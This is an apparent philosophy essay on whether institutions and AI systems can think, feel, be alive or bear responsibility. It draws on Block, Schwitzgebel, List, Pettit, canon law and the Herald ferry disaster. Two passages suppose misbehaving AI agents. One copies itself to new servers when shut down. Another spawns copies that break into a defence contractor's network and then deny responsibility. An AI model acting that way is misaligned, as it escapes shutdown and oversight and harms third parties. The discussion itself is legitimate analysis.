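A single model's output can contain something like a group discussion. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems and used another model to look for features of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

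Reasoning models showed much more of this than similar models without the same training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was about 35 percentage points more likely than the related DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, after the researchers adjusted for text length. In one task, R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. The judging model identified seven perspectives in R1's reasoning, including one that suggested new wordings and another that objected when a suggestion added an idea not in the original.

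This doesn't show that the debate helps, because models might argue with themselves more on the kinds of problem they are good at, or pick up the style in training. Kim and colleagues therefore took a smaller model derived from R1 and found a pattern in its internal activity associated with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

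This is good evidence that the pattern affects the answers, but weaker evidence that debate does. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results more often and go back after a mistake, both of which a person can do alone. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. Most of the improvement might therefore come from something specific to surprise, such as noticing that an answer is wrong.

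A training experiment gives more direct evidence for the role of conversation. The researchers trained small models on the same problems and correct answers, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. After 40 steps, Alibaba's Qwen solved about 38% of the puzzles when trained on dialogues and about 28% when trained on monologues. For Meta's Llama, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. In a separate run, an ordinary Qwen model began to question and contradict itself, even though the researchers rewarded only correct answers and the right format. It eventually caught up with the model trained on dialogues.

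Evans and colleagues use this study, which two of them also worked on, to support their view that intelligence is always social. They say that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the models' advantage on hard problems. This claim goes further than the experiments, which tested causes only in small models and mostly on arithmetic puzzles.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether such a model simulates a group or one mind imagining a group. Their results fit Huebner's suggestion that a single thinker may be organised like a team. But the voices in the text share one set of weights, and each can draw on everything the others have written. We cannot separate the objector from the other voices to find out what it would have concluded on its own. Unlike Hutchins's sailors, the voices have no separate abilities to compare with those of the whole, so the study can show that the organisation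 of reasoning matters without showing that there is a group that thinks.

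## Whether an institution could be conscious or alive

An organisation could remember, reason and change its plans without feeling anything. The Holy See would be phenomenally conscious if there were something it is like to be the Holy See, as there is something it is like to be one of its clerks.

### Block's nation

Functionalism appears to allow for institutions that have feelings. If pain is whatever state plays the causal role of pain, it shouldn't matter what the system is made of, so a system of people passing messages could be in pain. Block (1978) uses this implication as an objection to functionalism in his China brain thought experiment.

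Block first imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Lights inside the head show what the sense organs are detecting, and buttons move the muscles. A group of little men works the buttons, and a card on the wall shows the current state of the whole system. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. The men carry out a complete table of instructions that describes a particular person, so the body behaves just as that person would. Block then replaces the little men with the roughly one billion people then living in China. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the letter on the card, and they run the body for an hour.

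His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to functionalism, anything with the same functional organisation as a person has the same mental states.
2. For that hour, the nation and the body together have the functional organisation of a person.
3. So if the body burns its hand, the whole system feels pain, apart from anything that the billion people feel.
4. This seems absurd, and we have no independent reason to believe it.
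5. So we have a reason to doubt functionalism.

Block admits that a brain does not look likely to have feelings either. But each of us knows from experience that a system with a brain can feel, and nobody knows this about the nation. He also points out that people designed the system to imitate a human being. It would scream when burned whether or not it felt pain, so its screams are weak evidence that it feels any.

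Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned whether anyone can have a useful intuition about the case. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they calculated that representing the complexity of a mind in this way would take at least 10^30,000,000 people. If each person imitated one brain cell instead, about 10^11 people would be enough, still about twelve times the world's population.

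The example has little bearing on real institutions. Block's citizens follow instructions that reproduce one person's mind, whereas officials of the Curia handle marriage cases and investigate candidates the Pope might appoint as bishops. A functionalist could accept that the nation would feel pain during the hour its citizens follow the instructions and still deny that the Holy See ever does, because nothing in the Holy See plays the functional role of pain.

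### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

A more direct argument for conscious institutions comes from Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. By materialism he means the view that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised, with no immaterial soul or property involved. He argues:

1. Rabbits are conscious, since their bodies and nervous systems are much like ours.
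2. Aliens who behaved very much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind have bodies scattered over a wide area or made up of other animals, so a group can be conscious.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, a conscious group need not be very intelligent.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains special, to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
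6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Two invented species support the third premise. "Supersquids" think with a thousand tentacles that exchange signals by light, and they can send the tentacles off across the sea while remaining a single thinker. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of brain cells. They enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he was. Schwitzgebel thinks hardly anyone would doubt that antheads had feelings if they moved to Earth, joined our companies and married.

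For the fifth premise, he notes that the United States pursues goals, responds to threats and represents itself, for example through its census. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The country has 3 × 10^8 people with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells in each eye. If only one three-hundredth of what these cells detect counts as information from other people, the total is also about 10^14 connections.

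The same calculation is much less favorable to the Vatican. A Curia of 3,000 people would have about 10^9 connections. A mouse has just under 10^8 neurons by Schwitzgebel's figures, and if each has as many connections as a human neuron, the mouse has nearly 10^11 connections. The measure is crude, since most of what reaches the eye has no further effect, though Schwitzgebel says much the same is true of signals between neurons. He doesn't claim to know whether a company such as Exxon-Mobil would be conscious if the United States were.

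Schwitzgebel's argument is most doubtful where it moves from rabbits and aliens to a country. We believe that rabbits feel because they are built like us, and we would believe that the alien antheads feel because they talk and act like us. The United States is not built like a person and does not talk about its experiences as a person would. Schwitzgebel has to assume that whatever rabbits and antheads have in common, such as complex information processing to pursue goals, makes them both conscious. A materialist could reasonably reply that nobody knows this yet. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or given us a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

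### Ways of escape and their costs

**Conscious parts.** In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts that separately feel pain. He wanted to exclude swarms of bees, and the rule would also exclude the Holy See. But Block found a strange consequence. If tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each took over the work of one neuron, Putnam's rule implies that you would stop feeling anything, though you would still behave normally and say you felt fine. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends another way for materialists to deny that groups are conscious, which also limits when a conscious whole can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that Kammerer's proposal may not exclude actual groups, that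 it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it seems ad hoc.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, if one such system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. So people are conscious and nations are not, as long as brains integrate more information than nations do. But if an election had enough voters and ballot questions, organised in the right way, the country could integrate more information than its citizens' brains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that one more postal vote might then cause every voter to lose consciousness without anyone noticing a difference.

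The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on fast, closely synchronised activity in the brain. An institution whose officials write to one another over days or weeks has no such activity. However, Schwitzgebel imagines planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to pass from one part to another. If they otherwise behaved like us, it would be hard to justify saying they felt nothing just because they were slow.

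**Biology.** Perhaps only living brains, or things very like them, can feel. Every being we are sure is conscious has one. Searle held that a conscious system must duplicate the brain's causal powers, and he did not think any arrangement of beer cans and windmills could do so. But it is hard to say which of those powers matter. If only neurons can produce feeling, an alien without them could not feel pain, however much it seemed to suffer. If other materials can produce it too, we need to know what they must have in common with neurons, which Searle left to future science.

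David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because most of its abilities come from individual people's abilities and few from the relations between them. If two intelligent creatures sat in an anthead's hump and ran it by talking to each other, it seems natural to say that they would be conscious and the anthead would not. Schwitzgebel replies that parts of a rabbit's brain may also do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before passing on the result, and that 300 million people are very different from two. His reply is less convincing for a small institution, such as a panel of three judges deciding a marriage case, where nearly all the understanding seems to be in the judges' heads.

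A materialist could also deny that anyone is conscious, or hold that consciousness requires language. Requiring language would mean that babies and dogs are not conscious, and it might not even exclude the United States, which makes official statements.

### List on group agents

Christian List argues that organisations are agents, but he doubts that they have feelings. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), he separates awareness from experience. An agent is aware of something if it has the information and can use and report it. In this sense the FBI can be aware of a clue. List also finds something like sleep in his university, which closes its offices during the vacation but would "wake up" if the press uncovered a scandal. None of this requires experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels.

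To find out whether a group has experiences, we need a principle that connects what a system does with what it feels. List considers several:

| Consciousness goes with ... | Are group agents conscious? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agency or cognition | Yes | Simple robots and perhaps thermostats would be conscious |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Yes, if suitably organised | Many animals would not be conscious |
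| A living, mammal-like brain | No | People in comas have living brains |
| Synchronised brain activity | No | Activity is also synchronised in seizures, when people lose consciousness |
| A global workspace | Possibly | This may explain awareness and not experience |
| Integrated information | Hardly at all | The theory is controversial |

A global workspace is a central exchange through which specialised parts of a system share information. A meeting of department heads might serve as one.

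List thinks integrated information, usually written Φ (phi), is the most promising of these. To calculate a simple version, we divide a system into two parts, *A* and *B*. We fix the present state of *A*, set *B* at random, and measure how uncertain *A*'s next state becomes, in bits. We do the same with the parts reversed and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division in which the parts, allowing for their sizes, depend on each other least.

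Suppose two offices each answer yes or no every day. If each reverses its own answer from the day before, neither affects the other, and Φ is 0. If each copies the other's last answer, then setting one office's answer at random makes the other's next answer equally likely to be yes or no. This gives one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2. If there are two departments of two offices each, and each office copies the other one in its department, Φ is 2 for each department but 0 for all four offices together, because we can separate the departments without cutting any connection.

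List gives three reasons to expect a low value of Φ for real organisations. Large ones consist of fairly self-contained units, like the two departments. If a random process replaced some members of a central board, the others would probably carry on sensibly by following the procedures. And much of the information processing happens inside individual people's heads. The second reason is weaker for the Holy See, because a pope who issued decrees at random would cause confusion throughout it. But its Φ could still be low, because Φ depends on where a system is least integrated, and the marriage court could presumably work for a long time without much contact with the department for evangelisation.

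Some evidence supports the theory. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into an awake person's brain, the cortex responds with a complex and widespread pattern, whereas in people who have lost consciousness the response is local or uniform. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that would have a very high Φ while doing only mechanical arithmetic. List can accept this because his argument needs a high Φ only to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or a company, so his comparison of the two relies on informed guesses. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle be integrated enough, although their experience would probably be very unlike ours.

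Even List's co-author, Pettit, leans the other way. According to *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), he accepts group consciousness of some kind, though he hopes it is nothing too "challenging and mysterious". It isn't entirely clear whether he means felt experience.

### The same objections applied to computers

Several of the reasons for denying that an institution is conscious do not work against an AI model:

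| Objection | Institution | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Its links are too slow | Applies | Does not apply, as chips exchange signals far faster than neurons |
| Its parts are already conscious | Applies | Does not apply, unless circuits can feel |
| Its parts do most of the thinking | Applies at least partly | Does not apply, as no single circuit understands anything |
| It integrates too little information | Probably applies | Applies on ordinary computers, if the theory is right |
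| It lacks a living brain | Applies to the whole, though not to its members | Applies |

The fourth row reflects the fact that integrated information theory is about the physical machine and not the program. This is why it doesn't matter to the theory that a language model combines information from a whole document to choose its next word. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because of how its circuits connect. On their view, different hardware running the same program might be conscious. A global workspace, by contrast, could exist in software, so anyone who thinks a workspace is enough for experience should take the possibility of conscious AI more seriously.

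Fred Dretske's objection to Schwitzgebel is harder to answer for AI than for a country. Dretske held that a conscious being must have natural representations, and that mercury does not become conscious because we use it as a thermometer. He thought that a country's representations depend on the minds of others in the same way. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, not outside users. A chatbot's developers and users are outside it, so people who argue that a chatbot could be conscious cannot give that answer. They would have to show that training gives a model representations that guide what it does even if nobody interprets them. The maps of space and time that researchers have found inside language models are some evidence for this.

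Block's point about imitation is also more serious for chatbots. Schwitzgebel's aliens evolved separately and learned to talk about their feelings without copying us. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions without feeling anything. It may still feel something, but its reports about itself are much weaker evidence of that than an anthead's would be. Internal states that function the way fear or joy does would be better evidence, at least for a functionalist.

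### What people say about companies' feelings

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested whether people who have never studied philosophy make the same distinction as List. They asked participants to rate sentences about an imaginary company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Average ratings for sentences such as "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. Average ratings for sentences about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute intentions to companies, but not phenomenal consciousness.

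Participants did not seem to think that something needs a human body to have feelings. Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked if the chair could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the corporation Acme.

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offer a simpler explanation. Joy may sound wrong for a company because a company can't smile or laugh, while the enchanted chair seems capable of something similar. When they asked 22 students to rate sentences about behaviour, "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. This gap is about as large as the one between intentions and feelings, although it has nothing to do with consciousness.

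They also found a flaw in Knobe and Prinz's most direct test. People had accepted that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but not that it "is feeling regret". Only the first sentence mentions what the regret is about. Sytsma and Machery moved these extra words to the sentences with "feeling", and the preference reversed, though neither difference was statistically significant. It helps to put the average ratings from the two studies together:

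| | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, object mentioned | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Regret, no object | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Upset, object mentioned | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Upset, no object | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Mentioning an object raises the rating in every case, as Sytsma and Machery suspected. But the word "feeling" also lowers it in every row. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures in each row come from different groups of people and "Acme Corporation regrets" is unnatural English. Still, the wording may not explain all of the original result.

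In another test, 48 students read about a stockbroker who defines depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes. He then says either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The averages were 4.1 and 4.0, so "feeling" made almost no difference, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that both Americans and people in Hong Kong were less willing to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. List quotes their conclusion that the intuition against group experience is "to some extent, culturally specific".

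*Collective Emotions*, a recent study by Wu, Houlihan and colleagues, found that people attributed nearly the same emotions to a company as to a person. Each of the 150 online participants learned about either a lawyer or a law firm that bought up broad patents and used them to extract money from small organisations. They then read six possible sequels and rated how far the lawyer or firm experienced fifteen emotions. In one sequel, the lawsuit forces a charity against food waste to close, and the lawyer or firm stops making claims and donates to food banks. The average ratings for the lawyer and the firm had a correlation of 0.97 and were similar in size.

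This doesn't mean that the participants believed a firm can feel. The question was worded as if the firm could experience guilt, and some people may have been thinking of the lawyers who work there. Wu and colleagues also note that they did not ask about bodily reactions, such as a faster heartbeat, for which participants might have judged a firm and a person differently.

For AI, the evidence comes mostly from separate studies. Knobe's article in Scientific American discusses corporations and robots together, to see whether people think feelings require the right type of body. In later work, Sytsma and Machery found that people without philosophical training would say that a simple robot saw red, but not that it felt pain. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of experience. These figures can't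 be compared with those for Acme because the questions were so different. To find out whether people think a chatbot is more likely to feel than a company is, researchers would have to ask the same participants the same questions about both.

Such answers are also hard to interpret. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, points out that everyday language has no word for phenomenal consciousness, so researchers have to ask about pain or sadness instead. People do not always use these words as philosophers do. In one study, 70.2% of participants said that a wounded soldier who felt nothing during a battle was nevertheless in pain. So someone who says a company is in pain might mean only that something is badly wrong with it.

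Even if we knew what people thought about which groups or machines feel, we would not know whether they were right. Nobody has compared these intuitions with the facts, because there is no agreed way to establish the facts. People have had plenty of practice at guessing what other people and familiar animals feel, and they find out fairly often that they were wrong, but they get no such correction about companies.

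### Whether an institution is alive

Brown asked if the Vatican is alive, and knowing whether it can feel would not settle that. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but they usually mention reproduction, keeping internal conditions steady, and metabolism, in which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair itself.

Schwitzgebel argues that a country does surprisingly well by these standards. Farmers feed people who do not farm, doctors and soldiers deal with threats to the country, and nations reproduce by splitting, as the United States split from Great Britain. The Catholic Church also maintains itself by electing popes and training priests. When a diocese grows too large, the Pope can divide it, and the new diocese inherits the same law and much the same offices.

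The comparison between an institution and a living thing is weakest on metabolism. A cell uses its own chemistry to turn sugar into energy and into parts of itself. When the Vatican buys bread, its employees digest it, and the Vatican has no separate metabolism of its own. Taking in money and recruits is weak evidence that an institution is alive, since a football club does that too. An organism's parts also tend to depend on it more than an institution's members depend on the institution. A liver cell soon dies outside the body in ordinary conditions, whereas a clerk who leaves the Curia can find another job. This difference is one of degree, since a honeybee can't survive for long without her colony, and some biologists regard the colony as an organism.

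An institution maintains itself in something like the way a living thing does, but only because living people do the work. This is close to Brown's remark that where there is a living tradition, human beings do the living. The phrase "living tradition" still means something on that view. Judges decide cases by the 1983 Code of Canon Law, teachers explain it to students, and popes amend it, while the 1917 Code is of interest mainly to historians. The difference is in how people use the codes, since neither book is itself more alive than the other. A language is called living or dead in the same sense, which doesn't imply that it is an organism.

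Computer code can also be living in this sense, if people use and revise it. An AI agent could come a little closer to being alive. If it earned money online, rented its own servers and copied itself to new ones when a company shut the old ones down, it would maintain itself without relying on living members, though people would still run the power stations. It would have no metabolism, which would make it more like a virus than a cell in that respect.

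Someone who thinks that feeling depends on the chemistry of a living body would have no more reason to attribute feelings to this agent than to an ordinary chatbot. But some traits biologists associate with life, such as reproduction, can't be necessary for feeling. As Schwitzgebel notes, people might one day extend their lives enormously and stop having children, and they would presumably still feel pain.

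## What legal personhood and blame show

People can sue a company or sign a treaty with the Holy See, although neither is alive in the ordinary sense and probably neither feels anything. Both are legal persons, which means they can hold rights and duties. Lawyers developed legal personhood to settle who owns things, who owes money and whom a court may punish, so granting it to an institution doesn't amount to official recognition that the institution has a mind. Some writers now ask whether AI systems should have the same status.

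### From Innocent IV to the fiction theory

In the thirteenth century, church authorities sometimes excommunicated a whole cathedral chapter or town. Pope Innocent IV, a canon lawyer, forbade this in the 1240s because it could punish innocent members, and he told judges to excommunicate only the guilty. In his commentary on canon law, he also argued that words like "chapter" and "people" are names in law and not names of persons, so there is nobody to excommunicate. When a chapter goes to court, lawyers imagine it as one person, but only for the purposes of the case. The English judge Edward Coke similarly wrote in 1612 that corporations cannot be excommunicated "for they have no souls".

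Innocent still accepted that a corporate body could be fined for what its officers did on its orders.

Hobbes took the idea further in *Leviathan*. An artificial person in his sense does not have to think for itself, so almost anything can have a legal personality if somebody may speak for it. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge. A bridge cannot appoint its overseer, so his authority to have it maintained has to come from its owners or governors.

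By the nineteenth century, lawyers were arguing about what corporations are. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only human beings are persons by nature, and that the state treats other things as persons through a legal fiction. Otto von Gierke's realist theory held that guilds, towns and churches are real persons with wills of their own, which the state only recognises. The dispute mattered politically because a government that had created a church's personality could presumably take it away. A third theory treats a corporation as shorthand for agreements among individuals. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that theorists and sociologists have favoured the realist theory more than legislators and judges have.

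The American philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that courts did not need to settle what a person is. In a passage that Chesterman quotes, he wrote that they do their work "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". He thought that theory had more than once made a case harder to decide.

### Juridic persons in the Church today

The Code of Canon Law still contains both ideas. Under canon 113, the Catholic Church and the Holy See are "moral persons" by divine ordinance, so no human legislator made them persons. This claim concerns the source of their status and does not imply that they think. All other bodies become "juridic persons" through a provision of the law or a decree. A diocese or parish becomes one automatically when the competent authority lawfully establishes it.

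Canon 114 recognises both groups of people and collections of things as juridic persons, so an endowment that pays for seminarians' books can be one. A juridic person must have a useful purpose and enough means to achieve it. A group needs at least three people to form, but under canon 120 a single surviving member can exercise all its rights. Under the same canon, a juridic person lasts until an authority suppresses it or it has been inactive for a hundred years.

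These rules make sense as ways of protecting property and keeping promises, but they would be very odd as a theory of minds. Canon 1281 is equally practical, because the parish's legal personality helps determine who pays first. If a parish's administrator makes a contract that is valid but breaks the rules, the parish has to honour it and can then try to recover its losses from him.

A group may also be an agent without being a legal person. A smuggling ring with a leader, a treasurer and careful plans may meet List's conditions for agency, though no state would register it. Conversely, Chesterman points out that a river in New Zealand and temples in India are legal persons. Realists about groups can fairly say that the law usually picks bodies with organised procedures, because somebody has to receive the summons and obey the judgment. But that is a reason to look at the procedures for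 evidence of agency, since the certificate of incorporation adds none.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Blame might seem a better guide than legal status, because it makes sense to resent what a company did but not what a river did. Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had gone to his post on the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked for a warning light, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

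The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the company and seven employees with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but English law then required proof that someone senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not provide it.

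Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List adopts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich that has three conditions. First, something that can act, but that we do not treat as responsible, does harm. Second, nobody else is fully responsible for the harm. Third, an ordinary person who did the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition excludes hurricanes, because they do not act.

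Pettit argues that we should hold the company itself responsible because it faced a choice between safer and more dangerous procedures, had the captains' warnings, and could have changed its procedures. Blaming only individuals would also give people an incentive to organise themselves so that no individual is ever at fault. He and List add that blame can improve a group that is not yet fully capable of responsibility, much as parents treat teenagers as responsible to help them become so.

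An individualist can reply that the gap was smaller than it looks, because the managers who dismissed the warning light made a bad decision and perhaps deserved more blame than the criminal law could give them. Innocent IV's worry about harming the innocent also applies, since a fine on a ferry company falls on shareholders who had nothing to do with the doors. I find this less troubling for fines than for excommunication, because shareholders accept a risk of losing money when they invest. The argument about the managers is stronger, but even if each of them had received the blame he deserved, passengers would still have had good reason to demand that the company change, whoever worked there.

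Parliament eventually changed the law with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities were managed or organised causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. A jury can now convict without identifying a senior person who is guilty of manslaughter or believing that the company has a mind.

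### List's conditions for AI

List thinks AI systems can produce similar gaps. Suppose a self-driving car kills someone even though its developer, owner, operator and regulator were all careful. We might have blamed a human driver who did the same thing. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they could not predict. List thinks unpredictability alone does not excuse them, but that some gaps will remain.

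On his account, people are responsible for what a group or an AI system does only so far as they play one of three roles:

| Role | For a company | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager who knowingly and freely carries out a decision | An operator who knowingly and freely uses the system |
| Authorising | A director, owner or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
| Designing | A founder or policy maker | A developer, manufacturer or policy maker |

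These people may together deserve less blame than we would give a human being who did the same harm. List compares developers to the parents of an adult, who shaped their child but are not responsible for what the child does. The comparison seems too lenient on developers because, unlike parents, they can test thousands of copies of an AI system before releasing it and retrain it afterwards.

List recognises that a machine must be fit for blame before blaming it is justified, even if doing so would fill a responsibility gap. To be fit for blame, the machine must be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over what it chooses. List considers two ways to build the first ability. Engineers can program moral rules into a system, which makes the system easier to check, but it is hard to write rules that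 cover every case. Or they can train the system on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify.

List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine and war, only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility. Insurance or other assets should back that responsibility. If nobody can build a responsible system but people still want to use an autonomous one, he suggests strict liability, so that companies can't escape by saying that "the algorithm did it". The owner or operator would then pay for any harm, even if they weren't at fault.

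*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List's article in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that these conditions are too onerous. Human doctors often misdiagnose patients. If a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes, it would be a pity to ban it for lacking moral judgement, especially since regulators can test it and withdraw it. The reply also objects to the alternative, strict liability. A gap exists only if nobody is fully responsible, so strict liability makes somebody answer for more than they did. Certain people in a company have at least agreed to take that position, but it is unclear who should take it for an AI system. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without singling anyone out.

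The first objection has some force, but List does not ban amoral systems outright, so the objection matters only if the alternative is unacceptable. The second objection treats liability too much like blame. The manufacturer of a diagnostic system chose to sell it and profits from it, and a court can make the manufacturer pay without implying that anyone there behaved badly. The insurance scheme is still a good idea for medicine. It compensates the patient but leaves no one to blame, which may be quite acceptable when everyone was careful.

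### Values that somebody else chose

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that robots could be responsible even if they had every ability a moral agent needs. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values. If a kind man robbed a bank because a hypnotist had secretly given him the desire to do it, we would not blame him as we blame an ordinary robber. A robot gets all its values from engineers, so Hakli and Mäkelä think it lacks the autonomy that responsibility requires. As List reports, they also deny that collective agents are morally responsible. A company is similar to a robot in that its founders choose its aims and procedures.

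Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts the argument for most machines but not for groups. A company is designed too, but it can be responsible because its choices depend on human members who can choose freely. A machine has no such members. He makes an exception for a future machine whose designers specify so little that it has enough freedom of its own to be responsible.

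One weakness of the comparison with hypnosis is that the hypnotist wrongs the kind man by overriding values he already had, whereas an untrained AI system has no values to override. In that respect training is more like upbringing, and people whose parents raised them to be cruel usually still bear some blame. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that parents never control a child's values as closely as an engineer controls a program. That answer works better for robots that follow written rules than for systems whose training sometimes gives them tendencies their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. But for such a tendency to be the system's own in the sense that matters for blame, the system would also need some ability to examine and resist it.

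### Whom people blame

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested how ordinary people blame humans, companies and robots for the same act. In the story, a farming company called Shill & Co. has its potato fields managed by "Jarvis", who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Participants read that Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm, which gave twelve versions. The 513 participants included in the analysis each read one version and rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7.

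What Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Setting the other factors aside, knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong participants thought the act was, and the type of agent for about 0.1%. For blame, the figures were 22% and 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, but they blamed the robot significantly less than either when people fell ill.

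Oddly, participants who read that the robot knew about the pollution blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people look past the robot for a human who is truly responsible. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, because participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved and not how much Shill & Co. did. The difference was also barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), with only about 43 readers per version.

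The researchers then checked whether people spoke of the robot's knowledge only loosely. Participants could say that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information or was aware. They did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot or the company. So people apparently don't mean such statements metaphorically, at least when a short story describes the robot as making its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people are right.

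### Legal shells for AI agents

Before blaming an AI agent or its owner, people have to find out which agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and recruit some cheap ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and every other system involved denies responsibility.

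Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity means connecting each action to a human being who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart, as units with stable goals, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. They want thick identity because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run:

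1. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.
2. Its human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager. The A-corp performs a legal act, such as signing a contract, only if the act carries the certificate.
3. The manager can give other AI agents limited permissions.
4. Any certified act leads back to the owner, who may be liable if he could reasonably have prevented the harm.
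5. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp holds both. Its managers therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid costly lawsuits. A-corps that manage this badly will run out of money.

Arbel and colleagues say their proposal does not depend on AI being conscious. Like the canons on endowments, it grants legal personhood because doing so would be useful.

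Chesterman argues that the corporate precedent "fails in crucial respects". Companies consist of people, and he says their decisions can ultimately be traced to those people. AI systems are artefacts that even their makers may not understand. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. AI systems also don't need personhood to do business. When a trading program places an order, the law already treats the order as its user's, just as a written mistake binds the person who made it.

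The *Herald* case casts doubt on the claim that corporate decisions always lead back to individuals. The objection that A-corps could be empty shells is much stronger. Someone could set up ten A-corps with $100 each, and if one caused a million-dollar loss, taking everything it owned would hardly help the victim. Canon law requires sufficient means for juridic personality, and any law on A-corps would need a similar rule or compulsory insurance.

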